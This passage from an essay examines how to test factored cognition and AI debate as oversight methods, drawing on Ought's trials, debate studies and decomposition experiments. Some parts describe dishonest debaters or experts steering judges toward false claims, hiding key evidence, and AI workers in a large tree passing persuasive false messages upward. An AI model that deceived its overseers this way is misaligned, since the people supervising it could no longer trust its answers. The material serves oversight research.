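The Hanoi run had unusually good conditions for extrapolation. Meyerson and colleagues had a strategy that was known to work and could check every step automatically. They tested enough steps to measure a small error rate, and repeated them to see whether errors coincided. They could supply realistic inputs because a correct position in the puzzle is the same however it was produced. A researcher with a similar task, such as the permutation problem that Christiano and colleagues used, can reasonably treat the product of the per-step success rates as a forecast and check it with a full run.

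A tree of questions about a text has few of these advantages. Nobody can calculate the right set of subquestions, and two correct answers to the same subquestion may leave out different things. The answers an experimenter supplies in a component test may therefore be more helpful than those an isolated worker would pass on, and experimenters can measure the effect only with a joint trial.

Extrapolation is even harder in factored evaluation, where a dishonest expert can choose where to make a false claim and will look for the kind of step that most judges get wrong. Judges' average accuracy on ordinary steps then hardly matters. If judges accept a certain kind of unsound step 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent judges will accept it 65 per cent of the time. A component test could measure this error rate only if the experimenter already knew which steps the expert would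 choose.

Poor component results are easier to interpret. A process cannot succeed more often than its least reliable necessary step, so a step that nearly always fails is a good reason not to run the whole process yet. This does not hold if later workers can notice and repair the fault, as the coding agents did.

A joint trial can be small if it only has to check a forecast. In 20 complete runs of the 20-step task, a team should see about 7 successes if workers act alone and about 17 if majority voting works as predicted. The team can start with just two steps, with one worker passing their actual output to the next. If both steps are right much less often than *p*², the hand-off is probably losing information, and the team can find out what is missing before running the other 18 steps.

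## When does a failed whole-task trial count against the approach?

A whole-task trial can fail even if factored cognition works. Isolated workers will reach the right answer only if the task splits into self-contained pieces. They must also be able to do the pieces, and they need enough time, a good strategy for dividing the work, and a large enough tree. Philosophers of science call these further conditions auxiliary assumptions. A failure shows that either the hypothesis that the task splits this way or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but it doesn't show which.

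A supporter of factored cognition can explain each failure in Ought's trials without giving up the hypothesis. Some Relay players could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions, the Mosaic sessions lasted only an hour, and players of the music-review game never found a reliable way to question the experts. But a supporter could find an explanation after any failure, so it matters how plausible that explanation was before the trial began.

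### How far belief should fall

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the approach works, meaning that isolated workers can solve tasks like the one in the trial. The researcher also thinks it 80 per cent likely that the workers are able enough, 40 per cent likely that they have enough time, 40 per cent likely that they will find a good strategy if there is one, and 80 per cent likely that the tree can grow large enough. These numbers are invented. If the four conditions are independent, the chance that they all hold is

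0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

So the trial has about a 10 per cent chance of success if the approach works. It could also succeed if the approach does not work, for example because one participant solves the whole task alone in a single turn. Suppose the chance of that is 2 per cent. Bayes' theorem then gives the researcher's belief after each result:

P(works | failure) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48

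P(works | success) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

The failure hardly changes the researcher's confidence in the approach, because they expected the trial to fail whether or not the approach works. A success would be much more informative, but its overall probability is only 6 per cent.

A failed trial is much stronger evidence against the approach when the trial had a better chance of succeeding if the approach works. Suppose a trial succeeds 70 per cent of the time if the approach works and 5 per cent of the time if it does not. For someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the approach works, a failure lowers that confidence to 24 per cent, and a success raises it to 93 per cent.

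A researcher can move from the first kind of trial towards the second by checking the auxiliary assumptions. The next table continues the first example, with the chance of a lucky success fixed at 2 per cent. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the researcher has established | Chance of success if the approach works | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 48% |
| Workers have enough time | 26% | 43% |
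| Workers are able enough, and the tree can grow large enough | 40% | 38% |
| Workers would find a good strategy 90% of the time, if there is one | 90% | 9% |

The assumption that workers have a good strategy matters most and is the hardest to check. A researcher can confirm that workers have enough time by watching them, but can confirm that they have a good strategy only by seeing it succeed, which would already show that the task can be divided. The researcher therefore has to judge how hard people have looked for one. If a capable, well-practised group searches for months and finds nothing, the most likely explanation may be that no good strategy exists. This is why the lack of good strategies in the music-review game is more worrying than the unsolved puzzles in Relay, where most players made only a few attempts. Even so, Ought thought its players were the wrong people to search for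 strategies.

Repeated failures count for more only to the extent that their causes differ. Ten independent failures of the first kind would lower belief from 50 to 30 per cent. If the same flaw spoiled all ten, they would count as only one failure, and belief would fall only to 48 per cent. The 36 unsolved puzzles in Relay are somewhere between these cases, since the players, time limit and software were largely the same throughout.

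The calculation is fair only if people choose the probabilities before the trial. Otherwise, someone who would have given the trial a 70 per cent chance of success could decide after it fails that the chance was 10 per cent.

### Did Ought's trials confirm what companies already show?

One critic of factored cognition, writing after Ought's human experiments had ended, drew a harsher conclusion from Relay. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless. According to the participant, players spent their turns catching up and often repeated each other's work, and little progress carried over. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn. The critic thought this broadly matched the published results and showed that people had completely failed to divide the problems well. If all four solved puzzles were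 solved this way, even Relay's successes are no evidence for decomposition.

But his main evidence was how badly people in companies already divide intellectual work, and he said he had considered the approach hopeless for that reason before he knew how the trials had turned out. He would expect, for example, a business owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than an owner who knows what the business wants working with a lawyer who knows the law. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he thinks they still have no good general solution. He described the essay as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, and said his considered views were usually kinder.

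His starting estimate was so low that Relay could hardly have changed his mind. If he gave the approach a 5 per cent chance, a failed trial of the first kind would lower it to 4.6 per cent. A researcher who replied to him was much more hopeful about factored cognition but had also expected Relay to go badly. Before anyone had played, the researcher predicted that one hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person. At ten minutes a turn, that meant more than 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. Even that might not be enough, the researcher thought, unless one of the players was an expert who could solve the puzzle alone in under ten minutes. An easier, 45-minute puzzle seemed more feasible to the researcher, but perhaps only because the fifth player would solve it without using the earlier notes.

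Since both researchers expected failure, it could not settle their disagreement about whether a tree of AI systems would have the same problems as a group of people. The hopeful researcher gave several reasons it might not. Copies of one AI system could all be trying to do the task, without the private aims that cause office politics. They could also follow a much more elaborate procedure, because developers would only need to work it out once, whereas an organisation has to train every employee. And the tree could be far larger than any organisation. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

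The critic accepted the point about procedures, and thought that if the proposal depended on them, researchers should make them more central and test them on people now. He was not persuaded by the point about size, since organisations seem to get worse as they grow. He also described a problem that would be more likely in a very large tree, where a worker near the bottom might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, workers will pass it upwards whether or not it is true, and with an enormous number of workers, some messages will be very persuasive. If he is right, the size of the tree is not a harmless auxiliary assumption, because a larger tree gives the workers more capacity but also creates problems that a small trial can't detect.

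Another reader asked what would count as dividing problems well and what would change the critic's mind. This reader thought groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, often by giving people different parts of a job. The reader's example was that start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator seem to be worth more when they have more employees, though the reader had no data set to hand. The critic replied that companies may hire more people because they are already successful. He recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

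He also pointed out that a hundred people will get more done in a month than one person because they put in a hundred times the hours. Factored cognition depends on a stronger claim, that a group can succeed without any member doing a large part of the work. He agreed that some problems can be divided this way, and gave production lines as an example. He would be more likely to change his mind if his examples of burdensome coordination turned out never to have happened, or to be extremely unusual.

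Companies are poor evidence for either side because their employees are not isolated. A company's success doesn't show that people could do the same work without shared knowledge of the whole. An engineer who joined the discussion gave more relevant evidence, though only from his own experience. He said a team of ten can design a better product than any member could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with similar knowledge of the whole design. He thought a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would fail completely. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is to change the software, and somebody has to know about both to notice.

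The two sides also disagree about what it means for the approach to work. The critic was considering decomposition as the main way to make AI systems safe. For that purpose, he argued, people would need to be able to divide nearly every important problem, since a single exception could ruin the plan. By this standard, one important task that clearly can't be divided is very strong evidence against the approach, while many successes on other tasks are weak evidence for it. But as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, amplification could be useful even if a group of copies did only slightly better than one copy. A task that every group fails would not refute that claim, as long as groups still help on other tasks.

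### Why run a trial that will probably fail?

Failure in a trial that succeeds only 10 per cent of the time is weak evidence against factored cognition, but success may be good evidence for it. In a discussion of human experiments, Shah, the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that Ought had tended to choose experiments whose success would help to make the case that an AI system was safe, rather than experiments whose failure would imply that factored cognition could not work. He thinks this is why Ought talked about tasks as hard as the most difficult exercise in a textbook. He did not expect a small group of people to solve such an exercise without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought did either.

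This is an outsider's interpretation, and it fits Ought's long-term plans better than the trials it ran in 2018. A group that could reliably answer SAT reading questions would have done little to show that an AI system was safe. At the time, Ought only aimed for its exploratory trials to reach a stage where groups could reliably solve "simple" problems in pieces, and it expected this to take at least a few more months.

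Ought first wanted to solve simple problems reliably. This modest aim makes its failures weaker evidence than either side of the later dispute might suggest. A team that is still changing its tools and instructions has no reason to expect a high success rate, even if the hypothesis is true. But critics can reasonably measure Ought's progress against that aim, and Ought moved on from the reading questions without achieving it.

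### When a shorter test leaves out something important

Researchers often shorten the method so that a trial takes fewer resources, but they then have to assume that the shorter version still contains whatever makes the method work. Experiments on debate show how hard this can be to judge. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained that debate uses the same kind of question tree as amplification. The two debaters have the tree in their heads and follow one path down it until they reach a claim that a person can check.

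The shortest form of debate gives each side a single statement. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with up to three quotations. Some judges had 90 seconds with the passage, the quotations and the arguments. Others had the passage and the quotations, or only the passage. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not.

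Parrish and colleagues warned that this was not strong evidence against debate in general, because the two writers had worked independently and neither could point out flaws in the other's argument. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. Judges who had read everything chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time, and judges who saw only the story and the quotations did so 74.8 per cent of the time. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the figures were 64.7 and 66.7 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

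A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that longer debates did help. Each debate continued until the judge chose to stop, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time. They were right 74 per cent of the time in the comparison condition, consultancy, where the judge questioned a single expert who was equally likely to be defending the right or the wrong answer.

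The studies differed in almost every respect, including the number of rounds, so we can't conclude that the earlier tests had too few rounds of debate.

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers, the better half of a pilot group | 19 university employees, including 12 student debaters, who also took turns as debaters |
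| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Form of debate | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Open-ended, with questions from the judge |
| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments, or story alone | Story and quotations without arguments | One expert, who defends the wrong answer half the time |
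| Effect of debate | No clear benefit | No clear benefit | 10 percentage points more accurate |

The open-ended debates were only slightly longer than the two-turn debates, averaging 2.7 rounds. Michael and colleagues think it may matter more that their debaters never knew which round would be the last. A debater who lies in the final round can't be caught, but in an open-ended debate there might always be another round. Judges could also ask about whatever confused them, and they had to pay attention to the debaters because they could not skim the story.

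Different comparison conditions make the results even harder to combine. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and quotations from both sides, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying. Even with the same judges and debates of the same length, the answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second. To answer the first question as well, Michael and colleagues would have needed a group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

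*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests debate length more directly, with language models as the debaters. It reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. It also compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer but the consultants do not respond to each other.

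| Format | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 percentage points on both the easier and the harder questions. On the easier ones, nearly all of that advantage came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, the exchange between the debaters may have contributed 3.7 points. The 10-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found could also come largely from hearing both sides, which one-turn debates allow too. There is therefore only weak evidence that Parrish and colleagues failed because their debates were too short.

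The positive result is somewhat uncertain. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions is roughly 0 to 21 percentage points. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. They checked their analysis with partial controls, but acknowledged that the conditions were not perfectly comparable.

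Michael and colleagues used fictional stories partly so that judges would start with no opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead reports on factual claims that people disagree about. Human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate, and debate produced better judgments than consultancy for every type of judge, human or AI. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore less likely to be peculiar to short stories. But this study also compared debate with consultancy, so it does not contradict the finding that arguments add little once a judge has good quotations from both sides.

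Michael and colleagues also ran a version that failed, with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right after 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. If this had been the only trial, it would have looked like evidence against debate. The human trial suggests that the debaters were the problem. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new quoted material per round as the human debaters, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

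The researchers examined the wrong verdicts from the human sessions to find their causes. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round. Better debaters and a rule against stopping early might prevent many of these errors, so they are weak evidence on whether debate can work. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the key evidence from the judge. A more skilful consultant would presumably hide it even better, so this failure counts against consultancy itself.

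Debate may have a similar weakness on harder questions. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, which Michael and colleagues discuss, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems with counterintuitive answers. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step was wrong. More capable judges or more time would not obviously help if even the honest expert can't find the error. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their own debates, but their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story. Barnes and Christiano had also chosen tricky questions to find where debate fails.

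## Does the choice still matter when language models do the work?

In trials with people, every change to the instructions takes another round of participants' time. If language models do the work, a researcher can change one instruction and rerun the whole tree immediately. The software can record every intermediate answer, and the researcher can replace one step and keep the others the same. A single run can then test both the tree end to end and each of its parts. But somebody still has to judge the results, and a model that could have answered the root question by itself can make a tree look better than it is.

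### Ought's first automated trees

Ought built an early system of this kind in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. It used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that need more than one fact, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The system split each question into subquestions, looked them up on Google and combined the answers. It got about 30 per cent of the questions right.

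Ought did not report how often each of the three stages failed, or how well a single search for the whole question would have done. The score therefore doesn't show which stage to improve, or whether splitting the questions helped.

In a second project, Ought scored only how GPT-2 broke questions into steps. To estimate how many cells a tiny frog has, for example, GPT-2 was supposed to ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first by the second. Its steps matched a person's 15 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been valid, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would also work. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that training language models to decompose questions might be promising.

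### Judging summaries of whole books

Wu and colleagues ran much larger trees with GPT-3, which they trained on one small subtree before moving to the full tree. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 first-level combined summaries, usually with two more levels above them.

The whole-book test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and each rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and writing the summary took over one, so at that rate the 80 readings and summaries took more than 1,000 hours. Faster software would not shorten this part of the trial. A person could do a single task from the tree in about a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole book.

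More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any individual task in the tree. This is partly because people judged a combined summary against the summaries it was based on, without checking the book. If one of those summaries gave an action to the wrong character, the combined summary could repeat the mistake and still get full marks. Only someone who had read the whole book would count all the accumulated errors.

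Readers also noticed problems that are hard to see in any one part. Many of the summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues suspected that decomposition itself caused some problems. A detail in a mystery novel may become important only much later, so a worker who sees one early passage has no reason to keep it. Signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are a major theme of the book.

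Training on the whole tree did not solve these problems. A model trained only on the first small subtree summarised whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the final version of the large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the version before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several causes, including poor input summaries, which made human judges agree less often, but they could not rule out a bug.

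The component tests were more useful for choosing settings. Wu and colleagues compared several values of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For the smaller of two models trained to imitate human summaries, the temperature that worked best on single passages also worked best on whole books.

### Repairing the step that fails

Ought returned to factored cognition with language models as the workers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they improved a system that answers questions about scientific papers for Elicit, which had become a research assistant. They repeated the following cycle:

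1. Split the task into very few steps, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it.
2. Run the whole process on papers for which the correct answers are known, and score the final answers.
3. Read the intermediate outputs behind each wrong answer to find the step that failed.
4. Repair that step by changing its instructions, giving it more context or splitting it further.
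5. Run the whole process again, and stop when it works well enough or the time or money runs out.

Most of the questions were about randomised controlled trials in medicine and related fields. The table gives the accuracy of the first and best versions on the team's test papers.

| Question | Answers tested | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo (a dummy treatment)? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
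| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper describe? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers, from the QASPER dataset | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The question about keeping to treatment shows how the cycle works. The first version gave 64 wrong answers, and in 51 of them it said the paper did not mention the subject when it did. Each of those 51 times, the first step had picked a paragraph that did not contain the answer. To find out how much this step mattered, Reppert and colleagues replaced it with an oracle that supplied the right text, and kept the answering step the same. Accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent. Finding the right paragraph was therefore the biggest problem, but the answering step also needed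 work.

Their new method for choosing paragraphs found 76 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 9 per cent before. Yet final accuracy rose only from 53 to 61 per cent, partly because for 79 of the 135 answers the paper contained no information on the subject, so a better search could not help. Accuracy reached 70 per cent after they gave the answering step worked examples, which showed it what to include, such as numerical details. The best version missed far fewer answers than the first, but the number of times it gave an answer when the paper had none rose from 6 to 12.

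The intermediate outputs also showed which repairs had worked. The system had two methods for deciding whether a trial used a placebo. One identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any received a placebo, and the other checked every paragraph for evidence of one. Together they scored 98 per cent, but nearly all the improvement came from checking the paragraphs. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo group, a later step decided that participants might have known which group they were in, and the method returned "unclear". With only the final score, the team might have thought that both methods worked.

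Reppert and colleagues inspected these outputs with the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which Ought (2022) released with a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*. The tutorial uses the term "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. ICE records each call in a recipe, including the exact prompt and the model's reply. It displays the calls as a tree, in a sortable, filterable table, and one at a time in a detailed view. A researcher who finds a wrong answer can read in the tree what each step passed on, then use the table to see whether the same step failed on other papers. The software's listing, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, states that people, models or a mixture of the two can carry out the same recipe.

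### Changing one step while the rest stays fixed

A team that can repair only one step may gain more by choosing a later step than the earliest one, even though all later steps depend on the earliest. Bu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a process that lost information at one hand-off. They let a single stage see the original problem again and kept everything else the same. On a problem set called MATH-500, letting the stage before the loss see the problem lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 7 percentage points for all seven models. For gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell by 2.5 points when they changed the stage before the loss and rose by 23.5 when they changed the stage after it. Letting every stage see the problem raised that model's accuracy by 25 points, only 1.5 more than changing the stage after the loss.

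This kind of experiment is harder with agents that decide for themselves what to do next. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) concludes that the effect of a single step can be defined but would take too many reruns to measure in practice. If a step raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a researcher would need nearly 400 runs with the step and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

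### Where step scores and final scores disagree

Recent studies of language models often score the steps as well as the final result, and a good result can hide a bad step. *CXBench* (2026) scores the two separately for AI agents in customer service. In its banking tasks, an agent can pass the check on the result by filing the right dispute about the right transaction, even if it never told the customer what the rules require. A bank could reasonably count that omission as a failure.

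A final answer can also be right because it never depended on the earlier step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) therefore separately counts how often a model solves the second of two problems and how often it solves both. In one example, the second problem is to find the greatest integer less than (√7 + √5)⁶, which is 13,535. The model doesn't need the first answer to solve this, so a correct solution is no evidence that it can build on earlier work. Likewise, a right answer at the root of a decomposition tree is no evidence of this ability if the answers below it are wrong.

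*AgentEval* (2026) measures how many failures a judge misses when it looks only at the end. The judge was the language model GPT-4o, and people annotated the 150 test cases.

| What the judge assessed | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 41% | 8% |
| Each step separately | 67% | 15% |
| Each step, with a record of which steps depend on which | 89% | 7% |

Scoring the steps separately caught more failures but nearly doubled the rate of false alarms. The record of dependencies reduced the false alarms and helped the evaluation correctly identify the original cause of a failure 72 per cent of the time, up from 38. An exact check of the final answer might have caught more failures than GPT-4o did, but many open-ended tasks have no such check.

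Step scores can also mislead. In *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), an agent had to name images that contained certain evidence. It first named two, which met the condition for that step, but neither image contained the evidence and the final answer was wrong. After the researchers adjusted the agent, it correctly replied that no image qualified. This reply failed the step's condition, but the final answer was right. The researchers concluded that changes to a step should be judged only by the final outcome, but that would miss the kind of failure that *CXBench* measures. Another solution would be to accept "none" as a valid reply.

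Comparing a model's subquestions with a reference set has a similar problem. *From Query to Logic* (2025) reports the results below for questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia. The answer score, F1, measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of subquestions | Share of questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer than the reference | 12.4% | 0.408 |
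| Same as the reference | 46.4% | 0.479 |
| One more than the reference | 39.2% | 0.686 |

A component test that rewarded matching the reference would have favoured plans that led to worse answers. But this doesn't prove that an extra subquestion helps, because the system may have been more likely to add one when the question was easier.

Final-answer scores and step scores are most useful together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* divided the same five tax decisions among different numbers of AI workers. One worker got 72 per cent of final answers right, five narrow workers got 77 per cent, and two intermediate arrangements each got 83 per cent. The step scores may explain why the extremes did worse. The single worker tended to go wrong first when deciding which country's tax applied, and the five narrow workers when making the last decision, which draws on all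 the others. But with only 40 invented cases, the intermediate arrangements' lead over the five narrow workers was too small to meet the standard the study set in advance.

The same study inserted one false record in the correct format. Every arrangement became less accurate, and those with the narrowest workers lost the most accuracy. A component test with sound inputs would not have revealed this weakness.

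### Could the model have done it alone?

In Ought's reading trials, no worker could read the whole text, so a correct answer at the root would have been good evidence that the tree worked. A language model may already know the text from its training. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 questions about books and films without any summaries, it matched or beat the best published results on almost every measure. After they replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, their model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, though the altered text called him something else. Showing such a model only one passage does not limit its knowledge of the book to that passage, whereas it would for a person who had never read the book.

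A newer model may also be able to do the whole task in one call. In the experiments of Bu and colleagues, gemma-4-12B solved 86.5 per cent of the MATH-500 problems alone. When the work was divided into stages, it solved 45 per cent if each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 82 per cent if each stage also saw the problem. Even in the better case, decomposition made the results slightly worse, which someone who saw only the 82 per cent figure could not tell.

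When the divided version does better, it may be only because it used more computation. The tax study included a single agent with the same text budget as one of the divided arrangements. The agent was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than that arrangement, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero, so the extra text could explain any advantage of dividing the work.

Reppert and colleagues compared their system for identifying and describing placebos with a single prompt containing as much of the paper as would fit. Answers from the single prompt were correct about whether there was a placebo 69 per cent of the time and described it correctly 30 per cent of the time, compared with 98 and 65 per cent for the full system. But their model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, including its reply, and they thought their decompositions helped mostly by making better use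 of long texts. Current models can read an entire paper in one call, so the advantage might now be much smaller.

Even simpler methods did well on some tasks. A program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" correctly identified whether there was a placebo in 94 per cent of 48 trials, two fewer trials than the full system, but it scored only 10 per cent at describing the placebo. The papers had no information for 79 of the 135 answers about keeping to treatment, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 per cent, more than the first version of the system.

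Reppert and colleagues had a reason to prefer decomposition even if a single call is as accurate. They argued that a model trained only on its final results may learn to produce answers that look good but are worse in ways that are hard to measure. People can check a series of understandable steps more easily. To test this argument, researchers would have to measure whether reading the steps helps people catch errors, which a comparison of final accuracy can't show. Reppert and colleagues checked their steps against known answers, which a supervisor of a more capable system often wouldn't have.

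Decomposition can't supply facts the model lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) attributes about 67 per cent of the disagreements it examined to missing knowledge. When a tree fails for this reason, we learn little about whether the question could be divided.

### Repairs that work on only one set of questions

Quick reruns make it easy to keep adjusting a system until it does well on the questions used to test it. Reppert and colleagues had separate development papers, but they also studied the first version's errors on the test papers, including the 64 wrong answers described above. Their repairs may therefore work better on those papers than on new ones. They also scored seven versions of the system on the same test papers and reported the best. If seven versions were all 60 per cent accurate and made independent errors, the best score on a 50-question test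 would average about 69 per cent by luck alone.

Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the 30-point gains in finding experiments and groups. The 17-point gain on adherence to treatment is less certain. Reppert and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.006, but noted that the true value was somewhat higher because several answers often came from the same paper.

They tested their method on the QASPER questions to see whether it would work in a different field. The version that had done best on the medical trials was again the best, 31 points more accurate than the first version. This is good evidence that the improvement was not limited to the original test papers, though the answering step received new worked examples from QASPER. A method can easily fail such a check, as Bu and colleagues' rule for predicting the weak stage did on two new processes.

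## How do you design the simplest experiment that could fail?

A failed experiment is useful only if it makes the team change its plans. A team can keep a trial small by deciding what that failure would look like and working backwards:

1. State the claim, including who does the work, on what task, and compared with what.
2. Name the assumption most likely to sink it.
3. Write down, as a number, the result that would count as failure.
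4. Remove everything that result does not need.
5. Set a time limit and a rule for stopping early.

The loose hypothesis that people can split any cognitive task into ten-minute pieces is too broad to test first, because after every failure there is another way to split the task. It is easier to test how much slower people become when they work in ten-minute turns, and how the slowdown changes with the length of the turn. Both questions come from the original proposal for the relay game, whose author guessed that ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns much easier. He doubted that people could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns without translation tools, but he thought such tasks were unfair tests because this one would also take him a long time on his own. A task that one person could finish in an hour is a fairer choice.

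Goldhaber's account in *solving math problems by relay* shows the risk of skipping the third step. Ought might have held competitions between teams if groups had found the puzzles easy, but he mentions no plan for what to do if they failed. When most groups did fail, he didn't think there was much to conclude. The criterion also has to apply to a fixed design. Ought changed the judges' instructions slightly while collecting the film-review data. It doubted that this had affected the results, but a team can avoid the uncertainty by making such changes in a pilot.

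*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is a good example of the fourth step. A full argument that debate makes AI systems safe needs a trustworthy reward signal and several assumptions about training and misleading arguments. The paper tests one narrower prerequisite, which is whether a weaker judge can recognise correct answers more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser or seeing the answer alone. The test uses questions with checkable answers.

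A time limit lets an unfinished trial count as a result. If a team decides beforehand that a tree must answer its root question within two weeks, a tree that is still growing after that counts against the design, and the team can try a different design.

### Which assumption to test first

Suppose a project has two steps, and both must succeed. Step A takes two weeks and has a 20 per cent chance of failure. Step B takes one week and has a 60 per cent chance of failure. A team that starts with A goes on to B 80 per cent of the time, so it averages 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 weeks. A team that starts with B averages 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 weeks. The project has a 32 per cent chance of success either way, but a team that starts with B usually discovers a failure sooner.

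In general, let A take *a* weeks and fail with probability *p*, and let B take *b* weeks and fail with probability *q*. The average times are

A first: *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*

B first: *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*

Starting with B is quicker when *q*/*b* is greater than *p*/*a*, so the team should start with the step that has the highest probability of failure per week. That ratio is 0.6 for B and 0.1 for A. A should go first only if B's chance of failure is below 10 per cent, so a rough estimate is enough.

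The same rule works for any number of steps. Swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the average time spent on the others, so the team can compare the two as if they were the only steps. Repeating this sorts the whole list by failure probability divided by duration.

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends a broader version of this rule, which is to start with the tasks that are most informative per unit of time. One of his two measures of informativeness is the expected time saved, as in the example above. He thought this method would quickly become impractical with more than two tasks, because a researcher would have to compare every possible order. The swapping argument avoids that problem if the steps fail independently and the researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a step.

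His other measure assumes that a failure can come to light at any moment. For a step that takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *s*, the rate of failure is ln(1/*s*)/*t*. The two measures can rank tasks differently. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The first measure puts the easy task first, and the second narrowly favours the hard one. The first better suits a tree that gives no answer until the root judge finishes, and the second a component test in which verdicts arrive one by one and a bad trend is visible early.

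Steinhardt reports that he made little research progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes contributed too, so this is weak evidence for the approach as a whole. The ordering rule itself depends only on arithmetic and on estimates of risk and time. Steinhardt also advises looking for a quick way to reduce uncertainty about every part before completing any of them. For example, a team that plans to prepare 80 root questions could first try three by hand.

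### Adding a crude trial of the whole task

If steps A and B are component tests, neither shows whether the parts work together. A team could pass both and still have, say, a 30 per cent chance of failing the whole task, perhaps because a hand-off loses information.

The team's third option is to try the whole task in a crude form, with a few people, a shared document and no special software. Suppose this takes half a week and succeeds only if both parts and the hand-off are sound. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 22 per cent. A success would spare the team both component tests. But a failure says little about what went wrong:

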